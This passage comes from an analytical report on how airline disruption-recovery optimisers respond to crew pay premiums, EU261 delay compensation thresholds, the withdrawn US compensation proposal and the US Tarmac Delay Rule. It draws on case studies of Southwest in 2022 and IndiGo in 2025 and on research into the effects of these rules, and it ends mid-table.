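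This approach lets crews negotiate the price instead of leaving it to the software's developers. But if the premium is a percentage of salary, disrupting a captain costs more than disrupting a flight attendant. With a 50% premium on four hours' work, someone on €200 an hour receives an extra €400, and someone on €30 an hour receives €60. An optimiser that could disrupt either of them would pick the lower-paid person, even though that person's evening may matter just as much.

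Extra pay doesn't make crews less tired, and it may encourage them to accept work when they need sleep. It can therefore supplement limits on working hours but can't replace them.

### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

A winter storm disrupted airlines across the United States in late December 2022. Southwest took much longer to recover than its competitors. It cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). Andrew Watterson, the airline's chief operating officer, told staff at the time that aircraft were available but that its technology could not handle matching crews to them.

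The failure shows that an airline with enough aircraft and people can still be unable to fly its passengers if it can't work out which crews are in the right place with enough legal working hours left.

The US Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest and described it as 30 times larger than any earlier penalty for consumer protection violations. Most of it did not go to the government. The department's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) sets out how Southwest has met the penalty, after a change to the final instalment.

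| How Southwest met the penalty | Amount |
|---|---|
| Credit for frequent-flyer points already given to passengers | $33 million |
| Credit for providing $90 million in vouchers between 2024 and 2027 | $72 million |
| Payments to the US Treasury | $24 million |
| Credit for investment in its control centre | $11 million |

The penalty was for Southwest's failure to provide prompt refunds, flight updates and adequate customer service. It therefore gave the airline a reason to treat passengers better after a cancellation, but did not directly charge Southwest for the strain on its crews.

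The $11 million credit replaced a payment due by January 2026. The department granted it in recognition of $112.4 million of spending on the control centre, including optimisers for aircraft and crew recovery. Between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, Southwest rose from sixth to third among the ten largest US airlines for punctuality, and from eighth to third for the share of flights completed.

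The department attributes these results to the investment, particularly in the control centre. That is plausible, but Southwest spent more than $1 billion on its operations as a whole, so the rankings can't show how much the optimisers contributed. The rankings also don't cover late roster changes or unplanned nights away, so they don't show whether crews fared better.

Southwest's pilots and flight attendants ratified new contracts in 2024 that raised their pay. Higher wages make extra hours more expensive for the airline, but they don't by themselves set a price for a lost day off.

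### IndiGo in December 2025

IndiGo, India's largest airline, ran short of pilots who could legally fly its schedule soon after new duty rules took full effect on 1 November 2025. The rules cut the number of landings a pilot could make at night to two and extended the period that counts as night by an hour, to 6 am. They also required at least 48 hours of weekly rest, according to South First's *As IndiGo meltdown continues, DGCA drops weekly rest rule*.

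From 3 to 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers, according to News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* gives about 4,500 cancellations for 1 to 9 December, and Free Press Journal's *IndiGo Braces For Full Compliance As FDTL Exemption Expires* (2026) gives about 5,689 for the whole disruption.

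An inquiry by India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), blamed IndiGo's December flight disruptions on "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the rules and weak management. It found that the airline had focused on maximising its use of crews and aircraft and had left too little slack in its rosters. Scroll's *DGCA fines IndiGo Rs 22.2 crore for December flight disruptions* reports that IndiGo had designed rosters to maximise duty periods. These findings concern advance planning and don't identify a fault in a recovery optimiser. But when a schedule uses nearly all of its crews' legal hours, even an excellent optimiser may have no crew available to take over a late flight.

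On 5 December the regulator relaxed the rules. Central Chronicle's *DGCA grants IndiGo relaxation in night-duty rules for pilots* (2025) reports that, until 10 February 2026, night duty for IndiGo's pilots would again end at 5 am, and the airline was exempt from limits of eight hours' flying and ten hours' duty on shifts that ran into the night. Pilots could make up to six night landings instead of two. The regulator also let airlines count leave towards weekly rest, as National Herald's *DGCA temporarily eases FDTL rules to help IndiGo recover* explains, so a pilot who took leave could lose a separate rest period.

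The regulator said that the exemption "in no way amounts to dilution of safety requirements", according to Rediff's *DGCA Exempts IndiGo Amid Flight Disruptions*. That is hard to accept at face value, because the exemption relaxed limits meant to reduce fatigue. The regulator did add safeguards. It reviewed IndiGo's progress every 15 days and, according to Outlook Business' *IndiGo Promises Disruption-Free Flights as Stricter Pilot Duty Norms Kick In*, ordered the airline to cut its winter schedule by 10%, which reduced the flying its pilots had to cover.

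In January the regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, or at most about 740 rupees for each passenger stranded between 3 and 5 December. NDTV reported that 18 million of this was for one-off violations and 204 million was for failing to comply with the new duty rules, at 3 million rupees a day for 68 days. The exemption covered the same 68 days. Although the regulator called the money a penalty, the exemption and the daily fine together worked much like a price of 3 million rupees a day for exceeding the new limits. Even when software treats a legal limit as absolute, a regulator can still weigh it against passengers' losses and change it.

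IndiGo used the exemption period to rebuild its crew reserves. According to Mathrubhumi, its crew buffer rose from zero in December to about 3% in February, and the number of crew sets per aircraft rose from fewer than six to about seven. The exemption ended on schedule, and News On AIR (2026) reported that the airline had to comply fully from 11 February.

The dispute continued in July, when IndiGo's managing director, Rahul Bhatia, asked for a review of the pilot duty rules, saying that they reduced pilots' productivity and raised costs, according to Free Press Journal's *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules* (2026). In September the Federation of Indian Pilots demanded an end to the relaxations still in force and wanted airlines to do more than the law requires to measure and manage fatigue, according to Prokerala's *Pilots' body seeks withdrawal of FDTL dispensations*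 (2026). The federation cited six deaths of pilots on duty in three years, although that number alone doesn't establish that fatigue caused them.

*DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027* (Sam, 2026) reports that in October the regulator extended temporary relaxations for a third time, to 31 March 2027. Pilots may make up to three landings in certain parts of the night, on conditions that include resting for twice as long as they have worked. Airlines argue that they could need around 25% more pilots under the full rules. Pilots' groups were still asking for the weekly rest provisions to be restored, according to *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

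An official has said there will be no more exemptions after March. Pilots' representatives warn that repeated extensions let airlines rely on exemptions instead of hiring more crew. Their concern is reasonable, because spare pilots cost money every day, and an airline has less reason to pay for them if it expects the regulator to loosen the limits in a crisis.

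## Compensation for long delays as a price in the objective

EU261, the European regulation on air passengers' rights, makes airlines pay compensation for many long delays. The payment is a fixed sum owed once a delay reaches a threshold, so it creates a strong incentive for a recovery optimiser to prevent some delays but hardly any to shorten others.

### What EU261 requires

EU261 applies to every flight that leaves an EU airport, and to flights into the EU from other countries only if a European airline operates them. During a long wait the airline must provide meals and, if passengers have to stay overnight, a hotel. Passengers on a cancelled flight can choose between a refund and another way of reaching their destination. Those whose departure is at least five hours late can give up the trip and get their money back.

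The 2004 text promises compensation for cancellations and for passengers whom the airline turns away at the gate, but it does not explicitly mention compensation for delays. The EU's Court of Justice added that in 2009, in the *Sturgeon* case. Passengers who reach their final destination at least three hours late can now claim these amounts:

| Journey | 3 to 4 hours late | More than 4 hours late |
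|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 km | €250 | €250 |
| 1,500 to 3,500 km, and longer journeys within the EU | €400 | €400 |
| All other longer journeys | €300 | €600 |

Compensation depends on distance, not on the fare or on what the delay cost the passenger. If an optimiser counts compensation as a cost and can save only one of two full flights from a five-hour delay, it gives each long-haul passenger 2.4 times the weight of a short-haul one.

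### The step in the delay cost

For a short-haul flight that arrives d minutes late, the compensation cost is:

compensation cost = 0 if d < 180

compensation cost = n × p × A if d ≥ 180

Here n is the number of eligible passengers, A is the amount due to each, and p is the share of eligible passengers the airline expects will claim. KLM's delay cost already rises in steps, so its formula could include this step without any change.

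The next table assumes that 150 people are on board, that all of them claim €250, and that their time is worth €20 an hour.

| Arrival delay | Compensation | Value of passengers' lost time |
|---|---|---|
| 179 minutes | €0 | €8,950 |
| 180 minutes | €37,500 | €9,000 |
| 240 minutes | €37,500 | €12,000 |
| 480 minutes | €37,500 | €24,000 |

The 180th minute of delay adds €37,500 in compensation to the airline's costs and €50 to the passengers' losses. Over the next five hours, passengers lose another €15,000 worth of time, but the compensation stays the same.

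An optimiser can therefore lower the compensation bill by increasing total passenger delay. Suppose one such flight would be 200 minutes late and another 400. Swapping their aircraft would cut the first delay to 170 minutes and lengthen the second to 490. Total passenger delay would rise by 9,000 minutes, yet compensation would fall from €75,000 to €37,500. Pricing passengers' time at €20 an hour would add only €3,000 to the cost of the swap, so the optimiser would still make it. The price would have to exceed €250 an hour to change the decision.

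Other costs keep rising after three hours. The airline may have to pay for hotels and refunds, a very late aircraft delays more of the day's flights, and the University of Westminster estimates that goodwill costs for an A320 grow by about €14 a minute. These costs give an airline a reason not to delay a flight further once it has missed the threshold, but they are small compared with the jump in compensation at three hours unless the delay runs into the night.

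### Why the step is less sharp in practice

An optimiser has to choose a plan before it knows exactly when each flight will arrive. A careful one would multiply the compensation by the chance that the delay reaches three hours. If its forecasts have errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, an invented but plausible figure, the same flight has these expected costs:

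| Forecast delay | Chance of reaching 180 minutes | Expected compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 150 minutes | 2% | €850 |
| 165 minutes | 16% | €5,950 |
| 180 minutes | 50% | €18,750 |
| 195 minutes | 84% | €31,550 |
| 210 minutes | 98% | €36,650 |

Because the forecast is uncertain, expected compensation rises steeply around the threshold instead of jumping at it. Cutting a forecast delay from 195 minutes to 165 saves €25,600 in expected compensation, while cutting one from 300 minutes to 270 still saves almost nothing. An optimiser that used only the central forecast would assign no compensation to a forecast delay of 175 minutes, even though the actual delay could exceed the threshold.

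Connecting passengers can trigger the step at a much shorter delay, because EU261 counts the delay at the final destination, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Folkerts* in 2013. Suppose 20 people have 25 minutes to spare at a hub, and the next available flight leaves four hours after the one they booked. The airline's liability jumps by €5,000 once their first flight is more than 25 minutes late. A flight with many connecting passengers can have a series of such jumps, all well below three hours. The same rule is why the airline could owe €250 to each latecomer in the earlier example of holding a flight. The law treats flights as one journey only if they belong to a single contract, so a traveller who bought two separate tickets adds nothing to this cost by missing the second flight.

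### When a flight has arrived

A few minutes can decide whether an airline owes €37,500, so it matters when a flight counts as having arrived. In *Germanwings v Henning* (2014), a flight from Salzburg touched down at Cologne/Bonn 2 hours and 58 minutes late and reached its parking position 3 hours and 3 minutes late. The doors opened shortly afterwards. The Court of Justice ruled that a flight arrives when at least one door opens and passengers may leave, because until then they remain confined and cannot use their time freely.

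Under this ruling, taxiing and waiting for a gate count towards the delay. An optimiser that predicts only landing times will therefore underestimate how many flights cross the threshold. It may be worth giving the nearest free gate to a flight that lands 175 minutes late, even if another flight with more passengers has to wait.

The definition of arrival will change in October 2027, when most of a revised EU261 starts to apply. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2026) defines arrival as the moment when the aircraft is on its stand with the parking brakes engaged. The passengers in the Germanwings case would still qualify for compensation. But if an aircraft parks 2 hours and 58 minutes late and opens its doors four minutes later, the airline will no longer owe compensation.

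### Delays that the airline doesn't pay for

An airline owes no compensation if extraordinary circumstances caused the disruption and no reasonable measures could have prevented it. These circumstances must be outside both the airline's normal operations and its actual control. The revised regulation adds a list of examples drawn from the Court's rulings. According to a summary on the European Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026) page, they include natural disasters, war, bad weather, unruly passengers, and strikes by airport staff or air traffic controllers. Even then, the airline must provide meals and hotels.

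The exemption can make an optimiser treat equal delays differently. Suppose a storm threatens to delay one short-haul flight by four hours, a technical fault threatens to delay another by the same amount, and the airline has one spare aircraft. Courts usually regard technical faults as part of an airline's normal business, so the exemption usually doesn't cover them. If everyone claims, avoiding the delay caused by the fault saves €37,500 in compensation, while avoiding the storm delay saves none. The optimiser would send the spare aircraft to the flight with the fault, even if the other had more people on board or more passengers travelling with children.

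The condition about reasonable measures limits this bias. Passengers on the storm-hit flight could argue that using the spare aircraft for them was a reasonable measure. An airline can't be sure a court will accept its reasons, so a sensible objective would multiply the compensation for a possibly exempt flight by the chance of having to pay it, instead of setting it to zero.

### The effect on punctuality

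*Can consumer rights improve on-time performance?* (Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether EU261 makes airlines more punctual. It reports that flights covered by the regulation were 5% more likely to arrive on time and that their average arrival delay was almost four minutes shorter. The effect was strongest on routes with little competition and for legacy carriers, the long-established airlines that mostly run hub networks.

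Their method relies on a gap in the law. Between Paris and New York, EU261 applies to Air France's flights in both directions, but to an American airline's flights only from Paris. The researchers could therefore compare how each group's punctuality changes with direction. The following average delays are invented to show the calculation.

| | Flights from the EU | Flights to the EU |
|---|---|---|
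| European airlines | 12 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Other airlines | 10 minutes | 13 minutes (EU261 does not apply) |

European airlines are one minute more punctual flying to the EU than in the other direction, and the others are three minutes less punctual. If the difference between directions would otherwise have been the same for both groups, EU261 cuts delay by four minutes. This comparison cancels out fixed differences between airlines, as well as weather and congestion that affect everyone flying in the same direction. Comparing European punctuality with American punctuality would mix the effect of EU261 with differences in weather, airports and air traffic control.

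In *Consumer Rights Improve Service Quality*, an earlier summary of the research, Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski (2018) report using scheduled and actual times from November 2016 to July 2017 for the 15 busiest airport pairs linking the EU with other countries, plus some routes outside the regulation. Their model allowed for fixed differences between airlines, conditions on each route at each time, and whether an airline was flying from its hub.

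| Outcome | Estimated effect of EU261 |
|---|---|
| Average departure delay | 4.92 minutes lower |
| Average arrival delay | 3.90 minutes lower |
| Arrival delay on the most competitive routes | 2.53 minutes lower |
| Arrival delay on the least competitive routes | 7.78 minutes lower |

The effect is large compared with the average departure delay on international routes, which was about ten minutes. Scheduling more time than a flight needs can make arrivals look punctual, but it would not explain why flights left earlier, and the airlines subject to EU261 had tighter schedules than their competitors.

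The results by level of competition fit the earlier point that goodwill protects passengers least where they have few other airlines to choose from. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski suggest that airlines on such routes had made little effort before, so they still had cheap improvements to make.

### Limits of the comparison

Non-European airlines usually fly to the EU from their own hubs, and EU261 doesn't cover those flights. The model adjusts for hubs, but the adjustment works only if departing from their own hub affects European and other airlines similarly. Otherwise, unusual problems at an American hub on winter evenings could look like an effect of EU261.

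EU261 can also affect flights it doesn't cover. An American airline that wants to leave Paris on time must first get the aircraft to Paris on time, so EU261 may improve the incoming flight too. In that case the comparison understates the benefit. But an airline might also give its spare aircraft and best gates to the flights on which it would owe compensation, and let the others wait. The gap between the two groups would then grow partly because passengers on the uncovered flights were worse off, and the comparison would overstate the benefit.

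The study covered busy international routes, most of which carry higher compensation than short European flights. It also measures the combined effect of meals, hotels and compensation, so it can't separate the three-hour step from the rest of the law.

Records of flight times also can't show the weights in an airline's optimiser. An airline could cut its average delay by four minutes by keeping more spare aircraft, hiring ground staff, improving maintenance, telling controllers to watch connections more closely, or raising the cost of delay in its software. All of these would look the same in the records. Even if software was responsible, the same improvement could come from a high weight on a few flights or a lower weight on many. Because the data record flights, they don't show how the saved minutes were divided among passengers.

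### Whether delays bunch below three hours

If airlines responded sharply to the step, many flights would arrive just under three hours late and unusually few just over. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski report that they "do not observe any threshold behaviour" and that punctuality improved across all flights. They explain that most airlines on intercontinental routes use hubs, where a short delay to one flight can make a passenger miss a connection and reach the final destination several hours late.

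That explanation is convincing, but it does not rule out a step in the objective function. Flights close to three hours late are rare, so eight months of data on a limited set of routes would contain few of them. Forecasting errors would also blur any pattern, because an airline that aimed for a 170-minute delay would often end up with 160 or 185 minutes.

A stronger test would count arrivals minute by minute across several years of European short-haul flights, where fewer passengers connect. It would time each arrival by when the doors opened, and compare delays that required compensation with delays that were exempt. Bunching only among the delays that required it would be good evidence that the step affects decisions on the day. Airlines do respond to some cut-offs. Research that Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski cite found that US airlines reduced delay on flights about to miss a 15-minute punctuality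 target.

### The airlines' objections

Airlines object first to the cost of compensation. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski put it at over 0.6% of airline revenue in 2018. The travel news site Travel Tomorrow gives a figure of about €8.1 billion a year, which it attributes to the European Commission. Spread over roughly a billion passengers a year, that is about €8 each. Airlines have to recover this money, and if they raise fares to do so, passengers who are never delayed help compensate those who are.

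A draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, supports part of this case. It cites a study the Commission published in 2020, which found that the cost of complying with EU261 had risen significantly since 2011 and could lead airlines to offer fewer routes in the long term. The study also found that passengers cared most about getting help and reaching their destination soon, with compensation third.

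Much of the cost, however, is money that passengers receive, so it is a loss to the airline but not to airlines and passengers taken together. Higher fares to pay for it work like compulsory insurance, which is a bad deal for someone who would rather have a cheaper ticket and take the risk. Passengers who never claim also benefit, because the regulation seems to make flights more punctual. The threat to routes is harder to judge. It is most plausible for barely profitable routes whose flights are often late, but passengers on those routes may also have the fewest alternatives when something goes wrong.

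Another complaint is that the payments exceed the harm. At EUROCONTROL's value of €20.47 an hour for personal travel, a passenger would have to arrive more than 12 hours late to lose €250 worth of time. That makes €250 look generous as compensation for a three-hour delay, but it may not be generous as an incentive. If only a quarter of passengers claim, the airline pays an average of about €62 per delayed passenger, which is close to the value of three hours. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski add that generous payments make it profitable for claims agencies to pursue airlines, which helps to enforce the law.

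Airlines argue that the three-hour threshold encourages cancellations. Suppose that a short-haul aircraft breaks down and a replacement can be ready in four hours. The airline would owe up to €37,500 in compensation whether it flew late or cancelled, so compensation under EU261 gives it no reason to prefer flying. With a five-hour threshold, it would owe that compensation only if it cancelled. A statement quoted by the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore claims more broadly that a five-hour threshold could prevent up to 40% of delays.

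The reasoning about cancellations is sound, but a later threshold would also let an airline turn a delay of 170 minutes into one of 290 without paying anything. Whether passengers gained overall would depend on how many flights airlines saved from cancellation and how many they delayed longer. Airlines could test this by rerunning their optimisers on past disruptions with each threshold. A payment that rose gradually with the delay would preserve the advantage of flying over cancelling without creating a new range in which further delay costs the airline nothing.

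### The EU revision

In 2013, the Commission proposed compensation thresholds of five to nine hours, depending on distance. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski called the proposal a "drastic curtailment" of passengers' rights. Later proposals included a four-hour threshold and a €500 cap, according to Travel Tomorrow. In *Revision of the Air Passengers’ Rights Regulation* (2025), the European Passengers' Federation criticised the Council's 2025 position for weakening key protections. Euronews (2026) reports that the European Parliament rejected the Council's attempt to weaken them and effectively won the dispute.

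Parliament approved the final text on 7 July 2026 by 646 votes to 12, and the Council adopted it on 13 July, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records. The new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/2202, entered into force on 22 October 2026, but most of it applies only from 23 October 2027, according to *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026), a guide from the claims agency SkyRefund. Airlines are therefore still working under the old rules in December 2026.

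The revision keeps the three-hour threshold and the amounts the same, and the airline can still halve the payment on the longest journeys for delays of up to four hours. Inflation will continue to lower the real value of the payments, which had already fallen by over 20% by 2018.

It may nevertheless raise the step in the optimiser's costs, because more passengers are likely to claim. Airlines will have to tell passengers about their rights, and how to claim, within 96 hours of a disruption, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes landmark agreement on revised air passenger rights* (2026). They will also have to pay or explain their refusal within 30 days of a claim. However, passengers will have only nine months to claim, much less than many have now, which could reduce claims. If the share who claim rose from 10% to 30%, the expected cost of crossing the threshold with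 150 people on board would rise from €3,750 to €11,250. A share of 24% would be enough to make holding the flight cheaper in the earlier example.

Some of the other changes create new steps:

- **Rebooking:** if the airline has not offered a comparable new route within three hours of a passenger's asking to continue, the passenger can arrange one and reclaim reasonable costs. A slow optimiser could therefore leave the airline paying for tickets on other airlines.
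- **Early departures:** bringing a flight forward by more than an hour will count as cancelling it, so an optimiser can't treat an earlier departure as harmless.
- **Hotels:** in extraordinary circumstances, the airline can stop paying for a hotel after three nights. The cost of leaving someone stranded then falls, although disabled passengers, pregnant women, infants and some others keep the right to a room.

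The reaction was mixed. In *EU lawmakers agree to improve air passenger rights* (2026), BEUC, the European consumer organisation, welcomed the protection of compensation and said the list of extraordinary circumstances would prevent unjustified refusals. Leal (2026) reports in *Inside the EU’s bittersweet deal to update air passenger rights* that consumer groups thought the deal fell short, while airline associations saw no winners.

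In November 2026, member states also gave final approval to changes that should make it easier for travellers to enforce their rights and get refunds through third-party sellers after cancellations. These changes will also apply from 23 October 2027, according to aero.de's *Was sich 2027 bei Fluggastrechten in der EU ändert* (2026). They could raise the expected cost of a cancellation if more people recover their money, but they don't affect the three-hour threshold.

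### The US compensation proposal

In December 2024, before drafting a rule, the US Department of Transportation asked for comments on making airlines pay compensation for long domestic delays they caused. The department withdrew the proposal in November 2025, saying that airlines should be free to compete on the compensation and services they offer.

The proposal would have created a staircase instead of a single step.

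| Arrival delay | EU261, journeys up to 1,500 km | Amounts in the US proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 hours | None | None |
| 3 to 6 hours | €250 | $200–$300 |
| 6 to 9 hours | €250 | $375–$525 |
| 9 hours or more | €250 | $750–$775 |

An optimiser would have had a reason to keep limiting the delay of a flight that was already more than three hours late. With 150 people on board, all claiming the lowest amounts, the airline would have owed $30,000 at three hours, another $26,250 at six and another $56,250 at nine. Because the last increase was the largest, the airline would have focused most on the passengers who were already waiting longest. Within each band, however, an extra hour would have added nothing to the compensation owed.

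With the proposal gone, federal law sets no compensation for the time passengers lose on a late domestic flight. It does entitle them to a refund if the flight is at least three hours late and they decide not to travel. The refund creates a smaller step in the airline's cost at the same point. The size of that step depends on how many passengers take the refund and what they paid, so those who have to travel and wait out the delay add nothing to it.

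## Time limits on the tarmac and published punctuality scores

Two federal measures give US airlines reasons other than compensation to avoid particular delays. The Tarmac Delay Rule penalises them for keeping passengers on an aircraft on the ground beyond a time limit, and a monthly government report ranks them by the share of their flights that arrive less than 15 minutes late. Each measure targets one number, which an airline can improve while its passengers lose more time overall.

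### How the Tarmac Delay Rule works

On 14 February 2007, a snowstorm at New York's JFK airport trapped passengers in aircraft that had left their gates and could not return. Some were stuck for as long as seven hours, often without food. According to Yan, Vaze and colleagues in *Tarmac Delay Policies*, public outrage and pressure from consumer groups led the US Department of Transportation to announce the tarmac delay rule in December 2009. It took effect on 29 April 2010.

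The rule originally required airlines to let passengers off a domestic flight within three hours of closing the doors. The current version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Contingency Plan for Lengthy Tarmac Delays*, keeps that limit and sets a four-hour limit for international flights. However, a departing flight now complies if it begins to return by the deadline. Asking for permission to return is enough where air traffic control or the airport directs the aircraft, but the pilot must start moving the aircraft where the airline controls the area.

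A flight may stay out longer if the pilot decides letting people off would be unsafe, or if air traffic control advises that a return would seriously disrupt the airport. The airline must provide food and drinking water within two hours, as well as working toilets and any medical attention passengers need. Every three years, US airlines must also submit their plans for long tarmac delays, including how they will share gates in an emergency, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Submission of Air Carrier Contingency Plans*.

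The original maximum fine was $27,500 per violation. The law did not define a violation, so airlines assumed each passenger could count as one, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Airline Passenger Protections* (2011). The department chose not to publish a scale of fines because it wanted to keep its flexibility.

Actual fines were much lower than the maximum. By mid-January 2015 the department had issued 17 orders totalling $5.24 million. In the largest, it fined Southwest $1.6 million for 16 flights, or $100,000 a flight. The maximum for a flight with 150 passengers was $4.125 million.

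A recovery optimiser could include the rule in its objective function as an expected cost:

expected fine = q × F

Here q is the chance of breaking the limit and F is the fine. Suppose returning to the gate would cost the airline $50,000 more than waiting. Returning is then cheaper once q exceeds 1.2% if the airline expects the maximum fine, but only once q exceeds 50% if it expects to pay $100,000. Uncertainty about the fine can therefore make an airline far more cautious than the fines it actually pays would justify.

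### The decision to turn back

The crew of an aircraft waiting to take off can't know exactly how long the queue will last. Airline officials told GAO that they start discussing a possible return with air traffic controllers after about an hour. By two hours, the pilots are carrying out a plan either to take off or to go back. They had to decide this early because the original rule required that passengers be able to get off within three hours.

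A flight that returns may still leave later. But the airline may have to cancel it if no gate is free, the bad weather continues, or the crew runs out of legal working hours.

Airlines can also cancel before anyone boards. One airline told GAO that it had cancelled 10% more flights in advance since the rule began. Cancelling early gives the airline more control over where its aircraft and crews will be the next morning. It also avoids the expected fine, if the optimiser adds one to flights facing a long queue. Passengers avoid a pointless wait on board and can start looking for another flight sooner. However, some of the cancelled flights would have taken off within the limit.

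### Fewer long waits and more cancellations

The rule quickly reduced long waits. Yan and colleagues report that taxi-outs of three hours or more, measured from the closing of the cabin door to take-off, fell from 604 in 2009 to 11 in 2013. Lighter traffic can't explain the fall, because the number of scheduled flights was almost the same in both years and average flight delay rose by about 10%.

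But these figures include only flights that took off. If an aircraft returns to the gate after two hours and 50 minutes and the airline cancels the flight, the wait isn't counted, even though the passengers haven't left.

GAO compared cancellations in May to September 2009 with those in the same months of 2010. The adjusted figures in the table come from statistical models of flights between 70 airports. The models accounted for weather, the airline and details of each flight. The cancellation rates cover all flights that airlines reported.

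| Time on the tarmac | Cancellation rate, 2009 | Cancellation rate, 2010 | Adjusted likelihood of cancellation in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (still at the gate) | 0.98% | 1.16% | 24% more likely |
| 1–60 minutes | 0.03% | 0.03% | 31% more likely |
| 61–120 minutes | 1.16% | 2.23% | More than twice as likely (214%) |
| 121–180 minutes | 6.19% | 17.34% | More than three times as likely (359%) |

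The largest increases in the likelihood of cancellation affected few flights. Airlines cancelled 5,068 more flights in summer 2010 than in summer 2009, and 4,824 of the additional cancellations happened at the gate.

GAO describes these results as correlations. Its models use the year to represent the rule, so any other change between the two summers could look like an effect of the rule. The flights in each row may also differ between years. Fewer than half as many flights waited more than two hours in 2010, perhaps because airlines had already brought back the easiest ones to return.

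Fukui and Nagata (2014), in *Flight cancellation as a reaction to the tarmac delay rule*, followed individual airlines from May 2008 to April 2012. They found that after the department investigated airlines for long tarmac delays, those airlines cancelled more flights and held more at the gate, and the effects lasted at least two years. Fukui and Nagata estimate that these preemptive cancellations affected about 308,900 passengers in 2011. The harm was greater on the routes with the most and the fewest flights. Their results suggest that enforcement mattered as much as the wording of the rule, since an investigation would make an airline expect a larger or more likely fine.

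### The federal audit

A study commissioned by the US Department of Transportation reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that the rule increased cancellations in the summer of 2011 but had little or no effect in the summers of 2010 and 2012. The department's Office of Inspector General describes the study in *Effects of the Tarmac Delay Rule on Flight Cancellations and Delays* (2016), but its auditors considered the study unreliable.

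The study attributed a cancellation to the rule only if the aircraft had already spent at least two hours on the tarmac. It therefore missed flights that airlines cancelled earlier to avoid such a wait, which made up most of the increase in GAO's figures. It also didn't allow for weather. If rain caused many cancellations in one summer and the rule caused the same number in a dry summer, the study would have found no effect. These flaws make its results for 2010 and 2012 weak evidence that the rule was harmless.

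The auditors did their own analysis of 2,511 routes from late 2005 to the end of 2014. They expected the rule to have the greatest effect on flights that had often had long tarmac delays before it began, so they compared these with less exposed flights, allowing for weather, congestion and competition. They also combined data on the less exposed flights to build a "synthetic" group whose cancellations before the rule resembled those of the most exposed tenth. They used this group's later record to estimate what would have happened to the most exposed flights without the rule.

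Both methods showed that the rule increased cancellations for three years, until April 2013, but not afterwards. Among the tenth of flights that had most often waited two hours or more, the cancellation rate rose by 0.56 percentage points from about 3.4%, or seven extra cancellations a day.

Seven a day is about 2,600 a year. The long-delayed flights that Yan and colleagues studied carried roughly 96 passengers on average, so at that rate this would affect about 245,000 people a year. That is reasonably close to Fukui and Nagata's estimate for 2011, although the two studies cover different flights and use different methods.

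The auditors don't explain why the effect ended. Airlines may have learned that fines were usually far below the maximum, or they may have become better at bringing aircraft back and sending them out again.

### Simulating the effect on passengers

Yan and colleagues estimated how much time passengers lost, which cancellation counts don't show, by asking what would have happened if the tarmac rule had applied in 2007, when 1,654 flights took three hours or more to taxi out. Comparing a year before the rule with a year after it would have mixed the rule's effect with changes in weather, demand and airline schedules.

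They used the passenger delay calculator, a program that Bratu and Barnhart created in 2005 and that Barnhart, Fearing and Vaze later extended. It works in four steps:

1. It marks passengers as disrupted if the airline cancels or diverts one of their flights, or if their first flight arrives less than 15 minutes before the second one leaves.
2. It leaves everyone else in their original seats. Their delay is the delay of their last flight, and an early arrival counts as zero.
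3. It puts disrupted passengers in a queue in the order in which they lost their flights. For each one, it looks for seats on the same airline and its partners, then on other airlines.
4. It records how late the new journey arrives. If it finds nothing within a maximum delay, it assigns that maximum, which is eight hours for people disrupted between 5 am and 5 pm and 16 hours for everyone else.

The researchers took passengers' itineraries from Barnhart, Fearing and Vaze, who had reconstructed them from one large airline's bookings and government data, including a 10% sample of airline tickets.

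They then cancelled every flight in the 2007 data that took off after at least three hours on the tarmac, apart from 24 that later diverted to another airport. The cancellations affected 156,470 passengers. They moved later departures into the empty take-off slots if those departures could have been ready in time, and ran the calculator again.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
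| Average delay for passengers on the cancelled flights | 283 minutes | 617 minutes |
| Average delay for everyone else | 30.96 minutes | 30.97 minutes |
| Total passenger delay | 15,104 million minutes | 15,162 million minutes |

Passengers on the cancelled flights arrived more than ten hours late on average, instead of less than five. They bore 91% of the 57.3 million minute increase in total delay. The rest fell on other travellers, such as those who lost a replacement seat to someone from a cancelled flight.

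The amount of tarmac time saved depends on when the airline gives up on the flight. Yan and colleagues considered three possibilities.

| When the passengers get off | Tarmac time saved | Extra passenger delay per minute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 33.3 million minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| After 1.5 hours | 19.3 million minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| After 3 hours | 5.2 million minutes | 11.1 minutes |

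The main result is the middle estimate, about three extra minutes of passenger delay for every minute saved on the tarmac. The estimates range from 1.7 to 11 minutes, depending on the timing of the decision. Cancelling at the three-hour limit is especially bad for passengers because they lose the flight after already enduring most of the wait.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The baseline assumes that the airline cancels every affected flight. When Yan and colleagues assumed instead that it cancelled a random 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of these flights, the ratio hardly changed, because the extra delay and the tarmac time saved fell by similar proportions.

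That test still leaves out flights that return to the gate, let passengers off and depart later. These would save tarmac time with less extra delay, so the ratio for the rule as a whole could be below three. But the simulation also makes the ratio too low by cancelling only flights that actually waited three hours. A real airline has to guess which flights will wait that long, and some of those it cancels would have left much sooner. Cancelling them adds a lot of passenger delay and saves little tarmac time.

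The researchers also varied other assumptions. The ratios below assume that aircraft return after an hour and a half.

| Assumption | Extra delay per minute saved |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.0 |
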